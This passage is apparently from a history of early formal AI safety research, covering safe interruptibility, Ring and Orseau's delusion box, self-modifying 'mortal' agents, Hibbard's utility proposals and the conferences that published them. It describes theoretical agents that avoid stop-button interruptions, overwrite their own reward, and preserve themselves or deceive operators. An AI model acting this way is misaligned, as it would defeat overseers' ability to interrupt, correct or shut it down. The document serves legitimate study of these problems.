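Here I(h) is 1 if there is a call for an interruption, for example because an operator has just pressed the button, and 0 otherwise. θₜ is the probability that the agent obeys the call at time t. If θₜ is 0.9, the robot has a 90% chance of standing still when the button is pressed, and otherwise carries on as normal.

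Orseau and Armstrong let the stop button fail sometimes because a learning agent has to explore. If people always stopped the robot at the warehouse door, it would never find out what the work outside was worth. The probability that the button works, θₜ, therefore starts below 1 and must rise towards 1.

They call a policy safely interruptible if, for every kind of interruption, there is some such schedule for θₜ under which the agent eventually acts as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In symbols,

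$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(V^{*}_t-V^{\pi}_t\big)=0,$$

where V* is the value of the best possible policy without interruptions and V^π is the value of the agent's normal policy. Both are measured from the situation that the interrupted agent has actually reached. A weaker version of the definition asks only that the gap shrink to zero on average over time.

An agent that plans for interruptions can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states, pictured here as rooms. In room 1 the robot can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to room 2. In room 2 it normally earns 1 again, but an interruption there forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, so always earning 1 is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and staying in room 1 for ever is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time in room 2, moving there is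 worth less than 1.75. A robot that maximises its reward with the interruptions included therefore stays in room 1, where nobody will interrupt it. It loses 0.2 compared with the best uninterrupted policy, however much experience it gains.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Orseau and Armstrong then asked what happens to two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Each keeps a table, Q, with an entry for every action in every state, estimating the total discounted reward that will follow. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the action it has just taken towards a target:

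$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\\
\text{Sarsa:}\quad & r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})
\end{aligned}
$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is the discount. Q-learning uses the highest entry for the new state, regardless of what the agent does next. Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent takes next, even if an interruption forced that action.

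Suppose the robot has just moved to room 2 and earned 1. The normal action there has an entry of 2. The forced action earns nothing, but the robot can resume work afterwards, so its entry is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. An interruption now makes the two algorithms learn different things about the move:

| | Target without an interruption | Target with an interruption | Average if half the visits are interrupted |
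|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

Staying in room 1 for one more step and then working normally is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. Q-learning therefore still favours the move. Sarsa comes to favour staying because it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including when it is interrupted.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, however rarely, and gradually shifts towards the actions it rates highest. Interruptions affect which experiences the agent collects, but its estimate of each action's value in each state still converges to what it would have been without them. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other.

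Sarsa needs only a small change to pass. When an interruption forces an action on the agent, the new version, Safe Sarsa, draws another action from the agent's normal policy and updates the table using the entry for that action instead of the forced one. In the example, it would almost always draw the normal action in room 2, giving a target of 2. Safe Sarsa's table converges to the same values as Q-learning's.

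In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) called the paper groundbreaking and described interruptibility as the part of corrigibility that is visible from machine learning. He summarised the method, roughly, as updating the agent as if it had received the reward it expected. This summary is slightly imprecise for Safe Sarsa, which uses the real reward and replaces only the next action.

### An ideal agent that accepts interruptions

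Q-learning and Sarsa can handle only simple worlds, so Orseau and Armstrong also looked for a much more capable agent that people could safely interrupt. They ruled out AIXI because it doesn't explore enough to be sure of acting optimally in the long run. They used an agent that Lattimore and Hutter had defined in 2011. It keeps an ordered list of all computable deterministic environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its experience, but occasionally takes a burst of random actions.

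They had to make these bursts of exploration more frequent. With the original schedule, the probability of ignoring a press would have to fall as slowly as 1/log(log t), which is still 38% after a million steps. More frequent exploration allows it to fall as 1/log t, which is about 7% after the same number of steps.

The proof shows that the bursts are rare enough for the agent to spend nearly all its time on its chosen plan, but frequent enough to correct a bad plan. If the agent settled on a wrong environment whose plan kept earning noticeably less than the best one, some short sequence of actions would expose the error. Because there are infinitely many bursts, one will eventually contain that sequence by chance, uninterrupted, and the agent will drop the wrong environment from its list.

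Orseau and Armstrong presented this as a counterexample to a worry they traced to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent might resist shutdown because it would lose reward. The result shows that great ability alone doesn't make an agent resist. But this agent accepts interruptions because its designers kept them out of the environment it learns about and plans for. The result therefore gives no reason to expect the same of an agent built in the ordinary way, and the paper's example of Sarsa suggests the opposite.

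### What the theorems leave out

All these guarantees apply only in the limit of endless learning. They don't bound how long a bias may last, so a robot could spend years avoiding the rain before the bias disappeared. The button also has to fail sometimes while the agent is learning. A designer can make failures rarer with a smaller constant in the schedule, but the agent then explores more slowly in the places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θₜ could rise faster without losing the guarantees.

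The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out irreversible accidents, which are a main reason for having a button. The theorems also require a table with a separate entry for every state and action. DeepMind's Atari program used a form of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, so the theorems don't cover it. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether all algorithms could be made safe so easily, and gave policy search as an example. Policy search adjusts the agent's behaviour directly instead of learning a value for each action. Developers of language models later relied heavily on methods of this kind.

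The paper assumes that the reward function is right. If the designers have given the agent a bad goal, they can use the button to stop it for a while, but it goes back to the same goal afterwards. The agent also has no reason to protect the button, a weakness Armstrong had already noted in his indifferent agents.

Orseau and Armstrong thought planned interruptions might need a completely different solution. If people switch a robot off every night at 2 a.m., they want it to finish what it is doing or put its load down first, but a robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it won't prepare.

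Press coverage was much less careful. In June 2016 the BBC reported that Google was developing a "kill switch" for AI. The paper's abstract does mention an operator pressing "the big red button", but the paper assumes a working switch and examines what a learning algorithm will learn from its use, rather than describing how to build one.

### The safety team after 2016

DeepMind's safety research soon moved towards experiments. In 2017 its researchers and a group at OpenAI trained agents from people's judgments about which of two short clips showed better behaviour, so nobody had to write a reward function by hand. Later that year a DeepMind team that included Orseau and Legg released a set of small grid worlds that tested agents on problems from the safety literature, including safe interruptibility. In some of them the team judged the agent by a measure that differed from its reward and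 was hidden from it. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but argued that real safety-critical situations were likely to have the same feature. Two standard deep reinforcement learning agents failed to solve the tests satisfactorily.

In August 2024 the company's AGI safety and alignment team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. In April 2025, 30 researchers, including Legg and Tom Everitt, published a long paper on DeepMind's approach to technical AGI safety. It focuses on misuse by people and on misalignment, in which the AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. The paper proposes training models to have the right aims, partly by using AI to help people judge the models' work. It also proposes monitoring the models and restricting their access to other systems, to limit the damage if the training fails.

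## Contributors outside the main groups

Some of the period's central papers came from people who worked outside the four groups. At AGI-11, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau presented two papers on agents that can change their own inputs or code. Ring worked at IDSIA, which Hutter had left five years earlier. Orseau was an associate professor at AgroParisTech, a Paris university for agriculture and the life sciences. Hutter's group in Canberra built on Ring and Orseau's model, and so did Bill Hibbard, who worked at a space science centre in Wisconsin.

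### What four agents do with a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) placed a device they called the delusion box between an AIXI-like agent and the rest of its world. In each cycle, the agent takes an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box. The program turns the observation the world sends into the one the agent receives. At first, the program passes everything through unchanged. The box represents any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out rewards.

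They compared four agents, which differ only in what they value and when:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Total reward over a fixed number of future cycles | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | The value of reaching a goal once, which halves with each cycle of delay | Yes, to show itself that it has reached the goal |
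| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much it has ruled out about the world by a fixed future date | Not consistently, because the box teaches it nothing |

The agents have to discover that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau worked out how confident each must be before using it. Let P be the probability that there is a box, and let r̄ be the average reward, out of a maximum of 1, that the reinforcement learner expects if it does not use it. Using the box is worth more than P per cycle. Working honestly is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), a generous estimate because it assumes that in a world with no box, honest work always earns 1. The agent therefore turns to the box, at the latest, when

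$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The agent needs to be about 67% sure of the box if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9.

A goal-seeking agent may need far less confidence. Suppose it would take ten cycles to reach the goal in the real world, but a sequence of three fake observations would also satisfy its utility function. If each cycle of delay halves the value, the real route is worth 2 to the minus 10 and the fake route is worth P times 2 to the minus 3, where P is the agent's confidence in the fake route. The agent prefers the fake route once P exceeds 1/128, which is less than 1%.

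The prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes while it learns, and it makes many in a complicated world. It makes fewer mistakes learning that some kind of box exists than learning exactly which world it lives in. Once it believes the box exists, it sets the box to produce a simple sequence, which it predicts perfectly.

The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, scores a history higher the less probable it was beforehand, so it looks for observations that contradict as many possible worlds as it can. It gains nothing from observations it writes into the box, because it already knows what they will be. Orseau later told MIRI that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal an agent cannot fake in this way.

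Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They supported this less strongly than their other three results. They wrote "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and the argument about knowledge covers an agent that already knows its true environment. They expected a learning version to behave similarly. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, also from 2011, Orseau proved that a learning version does eventually act optimally under certain ways of weighting the future, but only in worlds without randomness. Where there is randomness, the agent can mistake noise for information and, as Orseau put it, stare at a detuned television for ever. The agent he designed with Lattimore and Hutter in 2013 does not have this fault.

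Even a perfect knowledge seeker avoids only the failure of losing interest in the real world. Its utility function gives it no reason to leave people unharmed while it investigates.

### Agents that can die

The four agents risk nothing by using the box, because nothing in that model can damage them. The companion paper, Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), allowed the agent to rewrite its own code, which the environment could read but not change. Orseau and Ring then offered their agents the Simpleton Gambit, a very high reward for becoming a simpleton that repeats one default action. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that a utility maximiser accepts because nothing else offers as much reward, but an agent that has misjudged the offer ends up with very little.

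Suppose an agent has 100 cycles left and can earn 0.5 in each by working. It is offered the chance to become a simpleton, which would earn 1 per cycle if the offer is genuine and nothing if it is not. The agent accepts if it thinks the offer is more than 50% likely to be genuine. At 60%, it accepts a 40% chance of permanent failure. Ring and Orseau described agents that could lose their ability to maximise utility in this way as mortal.

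In the delusion paper, they also let the environment rewrite the agent. In one simple case, the agent's code is either the original or a simpleton that makes the box show a reward of zero. With its original code, the best reinforcement learner sets the box to show a reward of 1 in every cycle. Its total reward therefore equals the number of cycles in which its code stays intact, so it behaves exactly like what they called a survival agent, whose only goal is to remain unmodified.

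Survival agents can become very timid. Suppose that whenever an agent tries a certain action, the environment deletes the agent for one cycle and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this is likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it will not find out if the danger has passed.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because they can benefit from the delusion box only by replacing what they see, which blinds them to threats. Ring and Orseau suggested that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The reinforcement learner is the most worrying of the three because it can overwrite its reward without changing its other observations, so it can delude itself and still watch for anyone coming to switch it off.

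Omohundro had argued that agents protect themselves because survival helps with almost any goal. In Ring and Orseau's version, the original goal hardly matters, because an agent that controls its own reward has only its survival left to work for. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that the mere possibility of tampering with its reward later would give a modern AI system a reason to preserve itself and deceive its operators now. Ring and Orseau's argument is exact, but it assumes only two possible programs and an agent that knows its environment. They described extending it to learning agents as reasonable but did not prove it.

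*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), presented at AGI-12, treats the agent as wholly part of its environment, which stores the agent's code and memory and carries out its computations. The designer chooses only the initial bits, up to a maximum length, and the best agent is the initial pattern with the highest expected utility. In one example, the agent is a pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The utility function assigns 1 to each step in which a certain part of the pattern, its "heart", survives, so a good initial pattern has to avoid or deflect whatever drifts towards it.

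Some familiar results fail in these models. If the environment can read an agent's code, no reinforcement learner can match every other agent's long-run performance in every environment, because for each learner there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 to its program and 1 to all others. If the environment can also change an agent's memory, the best behaviour must sometimes be random. Orseau replied "don't blame the framework, blame the real world" when critics told him that the framework was too general and too difficult to use.

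### Hibbard's remedy for self-delusion

Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center and had a background in interactive computer graphics. To avoid the delusion box, he wanted a method that would work for many different goals, and he considered knowledge-seeking agents too specialised.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* defines utility by the state of the world in the agent's learned model, rather than by what the agent observes. If a cleaning robot programs its box to show a clean room, a utility function based only on observations would give the picture the same value as a clean room. Hibbard's robot also takes its own actions into account, so its model still contains a dirty room and a box that hides it. The robot does better by keeping its view clear, because it can then predict more accurately which actions will clean the room. In a deterministic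 world, this reason disappears once the robot has learned to predict everything.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compared the use of model-based utility functions with his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He predicted from his model of the world that the drug would make him stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cared about both now. He accepted that the method needs an accurate model, but thought that an agent without one would fail in simpler ways first, just as a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

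### The two-stage agent

An AI can have an accurate model and still have a bad goal. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a paper for AGI-12, described a chicken-and-egg problem in which a safe AI needs to know what people value, but learning this in detail takes a powerful AI. Hibbard proposed solving this by separating the learning from the acting.

The first-stage agent only watches. Many weaker AI systems, which Hibbard called surrogates, talk with every person, and the agent records what happens. It then reports the single program q that best explains the recorded history h:

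$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}\;P(h\mid q)\,4^{-|q|}$$

P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce that history, and |q| is the program's length in bits. The second factor penalises long programs. Suppose the history is the three observations 1, 0, 1. A program that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 each time matches it with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. If that program is 5 bits long, it scores 0.000125. An 8-bit program that lists the three observations matches with certainty but scores only 0.000015 because it is longer.

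AIXI averages over infinitely many programs, while Hibbard's method uses the single best one, which a computer could find. The search has a limit because there is always a program that lists the whole history, and no program longer than that one can be better. The search would still take far too long in practice.

Hibbard also proved that the first-stage agent has no reason to do anything except report accurately. The agent chooses its report after the history is over, so the report cannot change that history, and the agent does not predict what people will do with the result. The proof is sound, but it leaves much of the danger unaddressed because it assumes that people already have many safe surrogates of human-level ability. Building even one would be a large part of the problem.

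The second-stage agent acts in the world. To evaluate an action, it predicts the results, shows them to a model of each living person, and asks for a rating from 0 to 1. Hibbard noticed that if the agent asked people as they would be in the future, it could raise its score by making them easier to please, so it asks them as they are at present. It also counts only people who are alive when the model is made, so it gains nothing by creating contented new people.

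The agent averages the ratings after applying a curve that favours the worst off. With the curve x − x²/4, for instance, raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.18, while raising another's from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. Hibbard proposed updating the model, and perhaps the list of people, over time, but recognised that changing the utility function has its own risks.

He did not claim to have proved the second stage safe, but he argued that it would never cause human extinction, because every sane person rates extinction close to zero. That conclusion is too strong, because the agent would at most avoid actions that its model predicts will lead to extinction, and the model could be wrong.

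### How close was Hibbard to Stuart Russell?

In 2019 Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, published *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping advanced AI under control. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard wrote that the book's ideas were very similar to those in his AGI-12 paper. The paper had won a prize from SIAI but had "since been largely forgotten", and he took Russell's agreement as a form of vindication.

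Russell's first principle is that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. Hibbard's second-stage agent fits this well. Both men also imagined showing people possible futures and asking for their opinions. Russell suggested films, and Hibbard preferred interactive simulations.

Hibbard and Russell differ more on Russell's second principle, that the machine starts out uncertain about what people prefer. Russell's machine is still uncertain when it acts, which gives it a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off. Hibbard pointed out that his agent knows nothing about preferences until it has learned a model, but by the time it acts, it has chosen one model and dropped the rest.

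Suppose an AI could drain a lake to build homes. One model, with a probability of 60%, predicts that people would rate the result 0.8. Another, with a probability of 40%, predicts a rating of 0. Both predict 0.6 for leaving the lake alone. Hibbard's agent keeps only the first model, so it expects no benefit from asking people first and drains the lake. An agent that keeps both models expects 0.48 from draining the lake and 0.6 from leaving it alone. It expects 0.72 from asking first, because it would then drain the lake only if people wanted it to.

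Hibbard's agent is still uncertain about some things, because the program it chooses contains probabilities, including probabilities about what each person values. The agent also regularly learns a new program, but a better model would come too late to save the lake. Hibbard wrote that his agent follows Russell's advice to give every logically possible preference some probability. That is true of the programs it considers, but the one it selects may give some preferences zero probability.

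Russell's third principle is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences. Hibbard's agent learns models of people by watching and talking with them, then questions the models to get its ratings. Russell had long worked on a more direct method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their choices. He and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Hibbard acknowledged that not citing this research was a weakness of his paper. The omission is a little surprising because the paper does cite Russell's textbook when discussing machine translation.

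Hibbard was early in proposing that a powerful AI should learn each person's values and act on all of them together. He did not anticipate the role that Russell gave to uncertainty, and Russell's work on learning preferences predated Hibbard's AGI-12 paper by more than a decade.

Hibbard's two-stage agent is largely forgotten, but some of his other work is not. Everitt and colleagues strengthened his proof about self-modification in 2016, and *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, cites him with Omohundro and the Canberra group when it introduces wireheading. Hibbard combined his papers in a free online book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Hibbard (2014) described an agent that learns how its own computing resources affect the value it can obtain. For example, a chess program's rating rises fairly regularly with its search depth, so such an agent could estimate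 how well an improved version would play before anyone built it.

### Other independent authors

Omohundro continued to work on the drives he had described in 2008. *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012) uses a chess robot to show how a simple goal can produce antisocial behaviour. It also considers what changes when a rational system has limited computing power, a useful extension because theorists had often assumed it was unlimited.

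In 2013, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, completed *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a survey of proposals for protecting an agent's reward or utility function. He concluded that wireheading was still unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability, although many people thought such machines would choose not to do it. The Canberra group took up the question three years later.

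András Kornai, a mathematical linguist in Budapest, was much more optimistic in a paper on bounding the impact of AGI. His research group presented it at Oxford in 2012, according to SZTAKI's *AGI Impacts conference (Oxford, 2012)* (2013). Kornai started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose is logically committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of others. If that argument is valid, a machine at least as rational as a person would be bound by it too. Kornai made his conclusion conditional on somebody formally verifying Gewirth's reasoning. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis suggests the opposite, and the AIXI formula is a problem for Kornai's argument because it defines a supremely capable agent that will maximise any reward.

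Mark Waser proposed a safe motivational system for machines at AGI-10, and a year later defended "rational universal benevolence" as simpler and safer than Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. Ben Goertzel, who helped edit the proceedings of several AGI conferences, wrote on compassion as a universal ethic in 2004. Two decades later, he proposed metagoals to moderate how a machine's goals change as it modifies itself. Hibbard listed both men among authors on ethical AI. He described much of that literature, including his own earlier work, as "closely reasoned but not mathematical", so by a strict definition most of it falls outside formal AI safety.

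The amateurs on LessWrong were often more mathematical. In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory there. An agent that follows it carries out the plan it would have chosen before seeing anything, instead of choosing the best action given what it has seen.

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, turned this into exact models. His agent tries to prove statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this much", then takes the action with the highest proved payoff. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. Because both players run the same program, the agent can prove that cooperating gives 2 and betraying gives 1, so it cooperates.

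In logic, a false statement implies anything, so if the agent could prove that it will not cooperate, it could also prove that cooperating would earn it nothing, and might betray for that reason. To prevent this, Slepnev had the agent first check whether it can prove that it will not take some action and, if it can, take that action. A sound proof system can then never contain such a proof, which also removes the misleading proofs about what cooperating would earn. The agent needs an oracle to determine which statements are provable, so no computer could run it exactly. But it gave a precise answer in a case that MIRI later used to explain why decision theory was on its 2014 agenda.

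### Working without a group

Working independently left these contributors less time for safety research. Ring's main subject was continual learning, in which an agent keeps acquiring skills throughout its life. He published at least nine papers in 2011, and only the two with Orseau were about safety. He later co-founded a company to work on continual learning. Orseau had a permanent university post, while FHI's researchers were on short contracts. That security may have made it easier for him to pursue a framework in which, as he admitted, theorems were hard to prove.

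Credit depended more on whether other people could reuse an idea than on who employed its author. The delusion box, a function from one observation to another, takes one line to define. Everitt and Hutter used a version of it in their 2016 model of wireheading and credited Ring and Orseau. Hibbard's second-stage agent needs a model of everyone alive and several nested layers of simulation, so a reader could not easily take one part and prove something new about it.

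Outside contributors also worked with people inside the groups. Orseau wrote with Lattimore and Hutter and, after moving to DeepMind, with Armstrong. Hibbard thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then head of SIAI, for discussions of the AGI-12 paper. The two later co-wrote *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, but that paper did not develop the two-stage agent.

Contributors outside the main groups most lacked people to continue their work. At MIRI, *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) continued Orseau and Ring's work on embedded agents, using a similar model to study agents that change themselves only when they can prove the change is good. Hibbard had hoped that someone would find versions of his definitions that a computer could run, but unlike Russell at Berkeley, he had no doctoral students to do that kind of work on his ideas.

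## Conferences, workshops and journals that published the papers

Ring and Orseau's two papers on agents that delude or rewrite themselves took about five months to go from submission to publication. The deadline for AGI-11 was 1 March 2011. Anonymous reviewers read the papers, the organisers promised decisions by 26 April, and the conference opened on 3 August. According to dblp's contents page for the proceedings, *AGI 2011*, the two papers come first, on pages 1 to 20. Each is ten pages long, the maximum the rules allowed.

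The Canberra group, MIRI and the independent authors all published at AGI conferences. Some also published at conferences that FHI organised in Oxford, at workshops attached to a large AI conference and, from 2016, at an established machine learning venue.

### How the AGI conferences worked

The AGI conference series was for people who wanted to build machines with general intelligence, an aim they thought most AI researchers had given up. Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang, two of its founders, edited the first proceedings with Stan Franklin, according to VLDB's *AGI 2008*. The first conference met at the University of Memphis in March 2008. By 2016 Goertzel and Hutter were co-chairing the series, according to *Last call for papers* (Hutter, 2016).

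The Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) conferences stayed small. In *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009) reported 67 submissions, of which they accepted 33 as full papers and 13 as position papers. AGI-11 attracted 103 submissions, according to a catalogue entry for its proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), but the conference received only 65 in 2014 and 67 in 2016. In both of those later years, it accepted about half the submissions as talks or posters.

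The early rules left little room for proofs and little time to check them. AGI-10's *Call For Papers* allowed six pages for a full paper and two for a position statement. Submissions were due on 1 December 2009 and the organisers planned to reply by 20 December, so reviewers had less than three weeks. AGI-11 raised the limits to ten and three pages and gave reviewers eight weeks. Springer replaced Atlantis Press as publisher and put the papers in its Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence, a long-running series that university libraries already bought. Springer took the copyright, but the organisers asked authors to post free copies on their own websites.

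The programme committee considered both a paper's quality and how far it addressed "a topic of core interest to the AGI community" when deciding between a talk and a poster. An author had to attend, and each accepted paper needed its own registration, so Ring and Orseau had to register twice. At AGI-10, full papers got 15 minutes and position statements got 3, and each session ended with about 25 minutes of group discussion.

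Much of the programme concerned cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole artificial mind with parts for memory, perception and reasoning. At AGI-12, for example, Paul Rosenbloom presented two papers on the Sigma architecture, and Joscha Bach presented one on MicroPsi. The theory of universal AI was a smaller but regular part. Mainstream researchers came occasionally. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had a paper with Hamid Maei at AGI-10 on a new learning algorithm.

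Some safety researchers also helped run the AGI conferences. Hutter chaired AGI-10, and Orseau co-edited the AGI-14 proceedings, which contain two of his own papers. This was normal for the series, since Goertzel and Wang also published in volumes they edited. But it means the reviewers and authors came from the same small community.

### Safety papers at seven conferences

The table below counts the safety papers at each AGI conference from 2010 to 2016. A paper counts if its title refers to safety or containment, to what a machine should value, or to an agent deceiving itself, dying, changing its goals or behaving in unintended ways. The last column is a judgement-based list of related theory that doesn't meet this rule, such as work on self-reference. The titles come from the *Proceedings of the 3d Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (2010)* and dblp's contents pages for the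 2011 to 2016 conferences.

| Conference | Place and host or venue | All papers | Safety papers by title | Related theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-10 | Lugano, with funding from the city | 41 | 1: Waser | – |
| AGI-11 | Mountain View, Google | 51 | 5: Ring and Orseau (2), Dewey, Yudkowsky, Waser | – |
| AGI-12 | Oxford, alongside FHI's AGI Impacts | 38 | 2: Hibbard (2) | Orseau and Ring (2), Dewey, Demski |
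| AGI-13 | Beijing | 23 | 0 | – |
| AGI-14 | Quebec City | 30 | 0 | Fallenstein and Soares, Orseau (2), Hibbard |
| AGI-15 | Berlin, Academy of Sciences and Humanities | 41 | 2: Sezener; Bieger, Thórisson and Wang | Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor; Soares and Fallenstein; Daswani and Leike |
| AGI-16 | New York, The New School | 36 | 4: Everitt and colleagues; Everitt and Hutter; Martin and colleagues; Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy | Garrabrant and colleagues |

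By this rule, 14 of the 260 papers (5%) were about safety. Adding the last column brings the total to 26 (10%). Not all of the 14 were formal. Waser and Yudkowsky argued in prose, and both safety papers at AGI-15 were only four pages long.

The number of safety papers each year also depended on what a few researchers chose to submit. Ring and Orseau wrote two of the five in 2011, Hibbard wrote both in 2012, and Hutter's group wrote three of the four in 2016. In years when none of these researchers submitted a safety paper, such as 2013, the programme had none.

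### AGI-11 and the Solomonoff prize

Ring and Orseau's papers won the $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for the strongest contribution to AGI theory. The prize was named after Ray Solomonoff, whose method of prediction AIXI uses. According to AGI-11's *Prizes*, the judges valued the papers as steps towards "bridging the gap" between the mathematics and the practice of building AGI systems. Their reasons had little to do with safety. They hoped to build such systems, and a result about how the systems fail helped them understand the design.

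KurzweilAI.net sponsored two other $1,000 prizes, which went to a paper on reinforcement learning with neural networks and to Rosenbloom's work on Sigma. Twelve students won help with travel and registration. One of them, Tom Everitt, then at Stockholm University, was first author of two of the AGI-16 safety papers five years later.

Dewey's paper on value learning and Yudkowsky's on complex values appeared as short papers, though each is six pages long in the proceedings, twice the limit in the call for papers. Yudkowsky's paper is titled *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* in the proceedings but has a different title on the conference website.

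The theory prize did not become a regular award. The AGI-13 awards listed on the AGI Conference website include two Kurzweil prizes and a student prize for cognitive science, but none for theory or safety.

### FHI's conferences in Oxford

FHI organised its own meetings on AI from 2011, starting with the Winter Intelligence Conference that January, where Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke. Sandberg recalls that an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was published three years later, circulated among the participants.

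In December 2012 FHI held a second conference, AGI Impacts, at St Anne's College, Oxford, jointly with AGI-12. People registered for AGI-12 could attend free, according to ILLC's *News and Events*. Vincent Müller, who organised AGI Impacts with Bostrom, wrote in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) that about 150 people came to the main AGI meeting and the vast majority stayed for the one on risks. He thanked the AGI community for suggesting the link between the two meetings.

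According to an announcement on the Logic List, AGI-12 was for technical talks and AGI Impacts was for discussing risks and benefits, but Hibbard's two safety papers were in the technical programme. PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* lists them in a session called "Conceptual and Contextual Issues", with talks on a language interface for robots and on errors of human judgement.

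SIAI sponsored a $1,000 prize for the best safety paper at either meeting. Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) gives its full name as the Turing Prize for Best AGI Safety Paper, and 2012 was the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. Hibbard won it for *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, his paper on the two-stage agent. In *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, Hobson (2012) reported that Hibbard compared his work to studying climate change. Hibbard said that someone with large resources, such as IBM or Google, would build AI, and that he was part of a community studying its unintended consequences.

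SIAI's prize is weaker evidence of outside approval than the Solomonoff prize, because the winner was an SIAI research associate, at least by the time SIAI listed its publications for 2012. That list, in *Three new papers on AI risk*, includes the winning paper among those by research associates.

AGI Impacts was more selective than the main conference, but it chose papers from abstracts of 400 to 800 words. Müller and his colleagues accepted 11 of 39 submissions (28%) after double-blind review. Reviewers could judge from an abstract whether an idea was promising, but they couldn't check the argument. The 11 papers and two keynote talks led to nine articles in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2014. Müller reviewed these himself and ran them through plagiarism software, which he found useful for catching sloppy references and authors who recycled their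 own work.

Most of the nine articles were philosophical. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh tested five famous predictions about AI and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones. Miles Brundage argued that the nature of ethics itself seriously limits attempts to give machines an ethical code. The article closest to formal AI safety was by Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov, who started from AIXI and proposed an agent that learns values from more "mature" systems instead of maximising a reward. The issue also included Yampolskiy's survey of ways to protect utility functions and Kornai's argument from Gewirth.

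Müller seriously questioned whether rigorous work was possible yet, since researchers were speculating about something they knew very little about. He worried that the results might look "more like theological speculation" than science. He also noticed that none of the authors used the word "singularity" for the future of AI, and thought academics had come to see it as the trademark of an ideology. Authors who wanted academic credit evidently had to choose their words carefully, and SIAI's 2013 name change fits the same pattern.

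In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell gave the keynote and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part. The conference brought philosophers and computer scientists together, but the AGI series was a better venue for a paper whose main result was a theorem.

The AGI community also had its own peer-reviewed journal, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which was free to read. Hibbard published *Model-based Utility Functions* there in 2012, a year after posting it as a preprint. He had room there for definitions and examples that would not have fitted into ten pages.

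### The AAAI workshops

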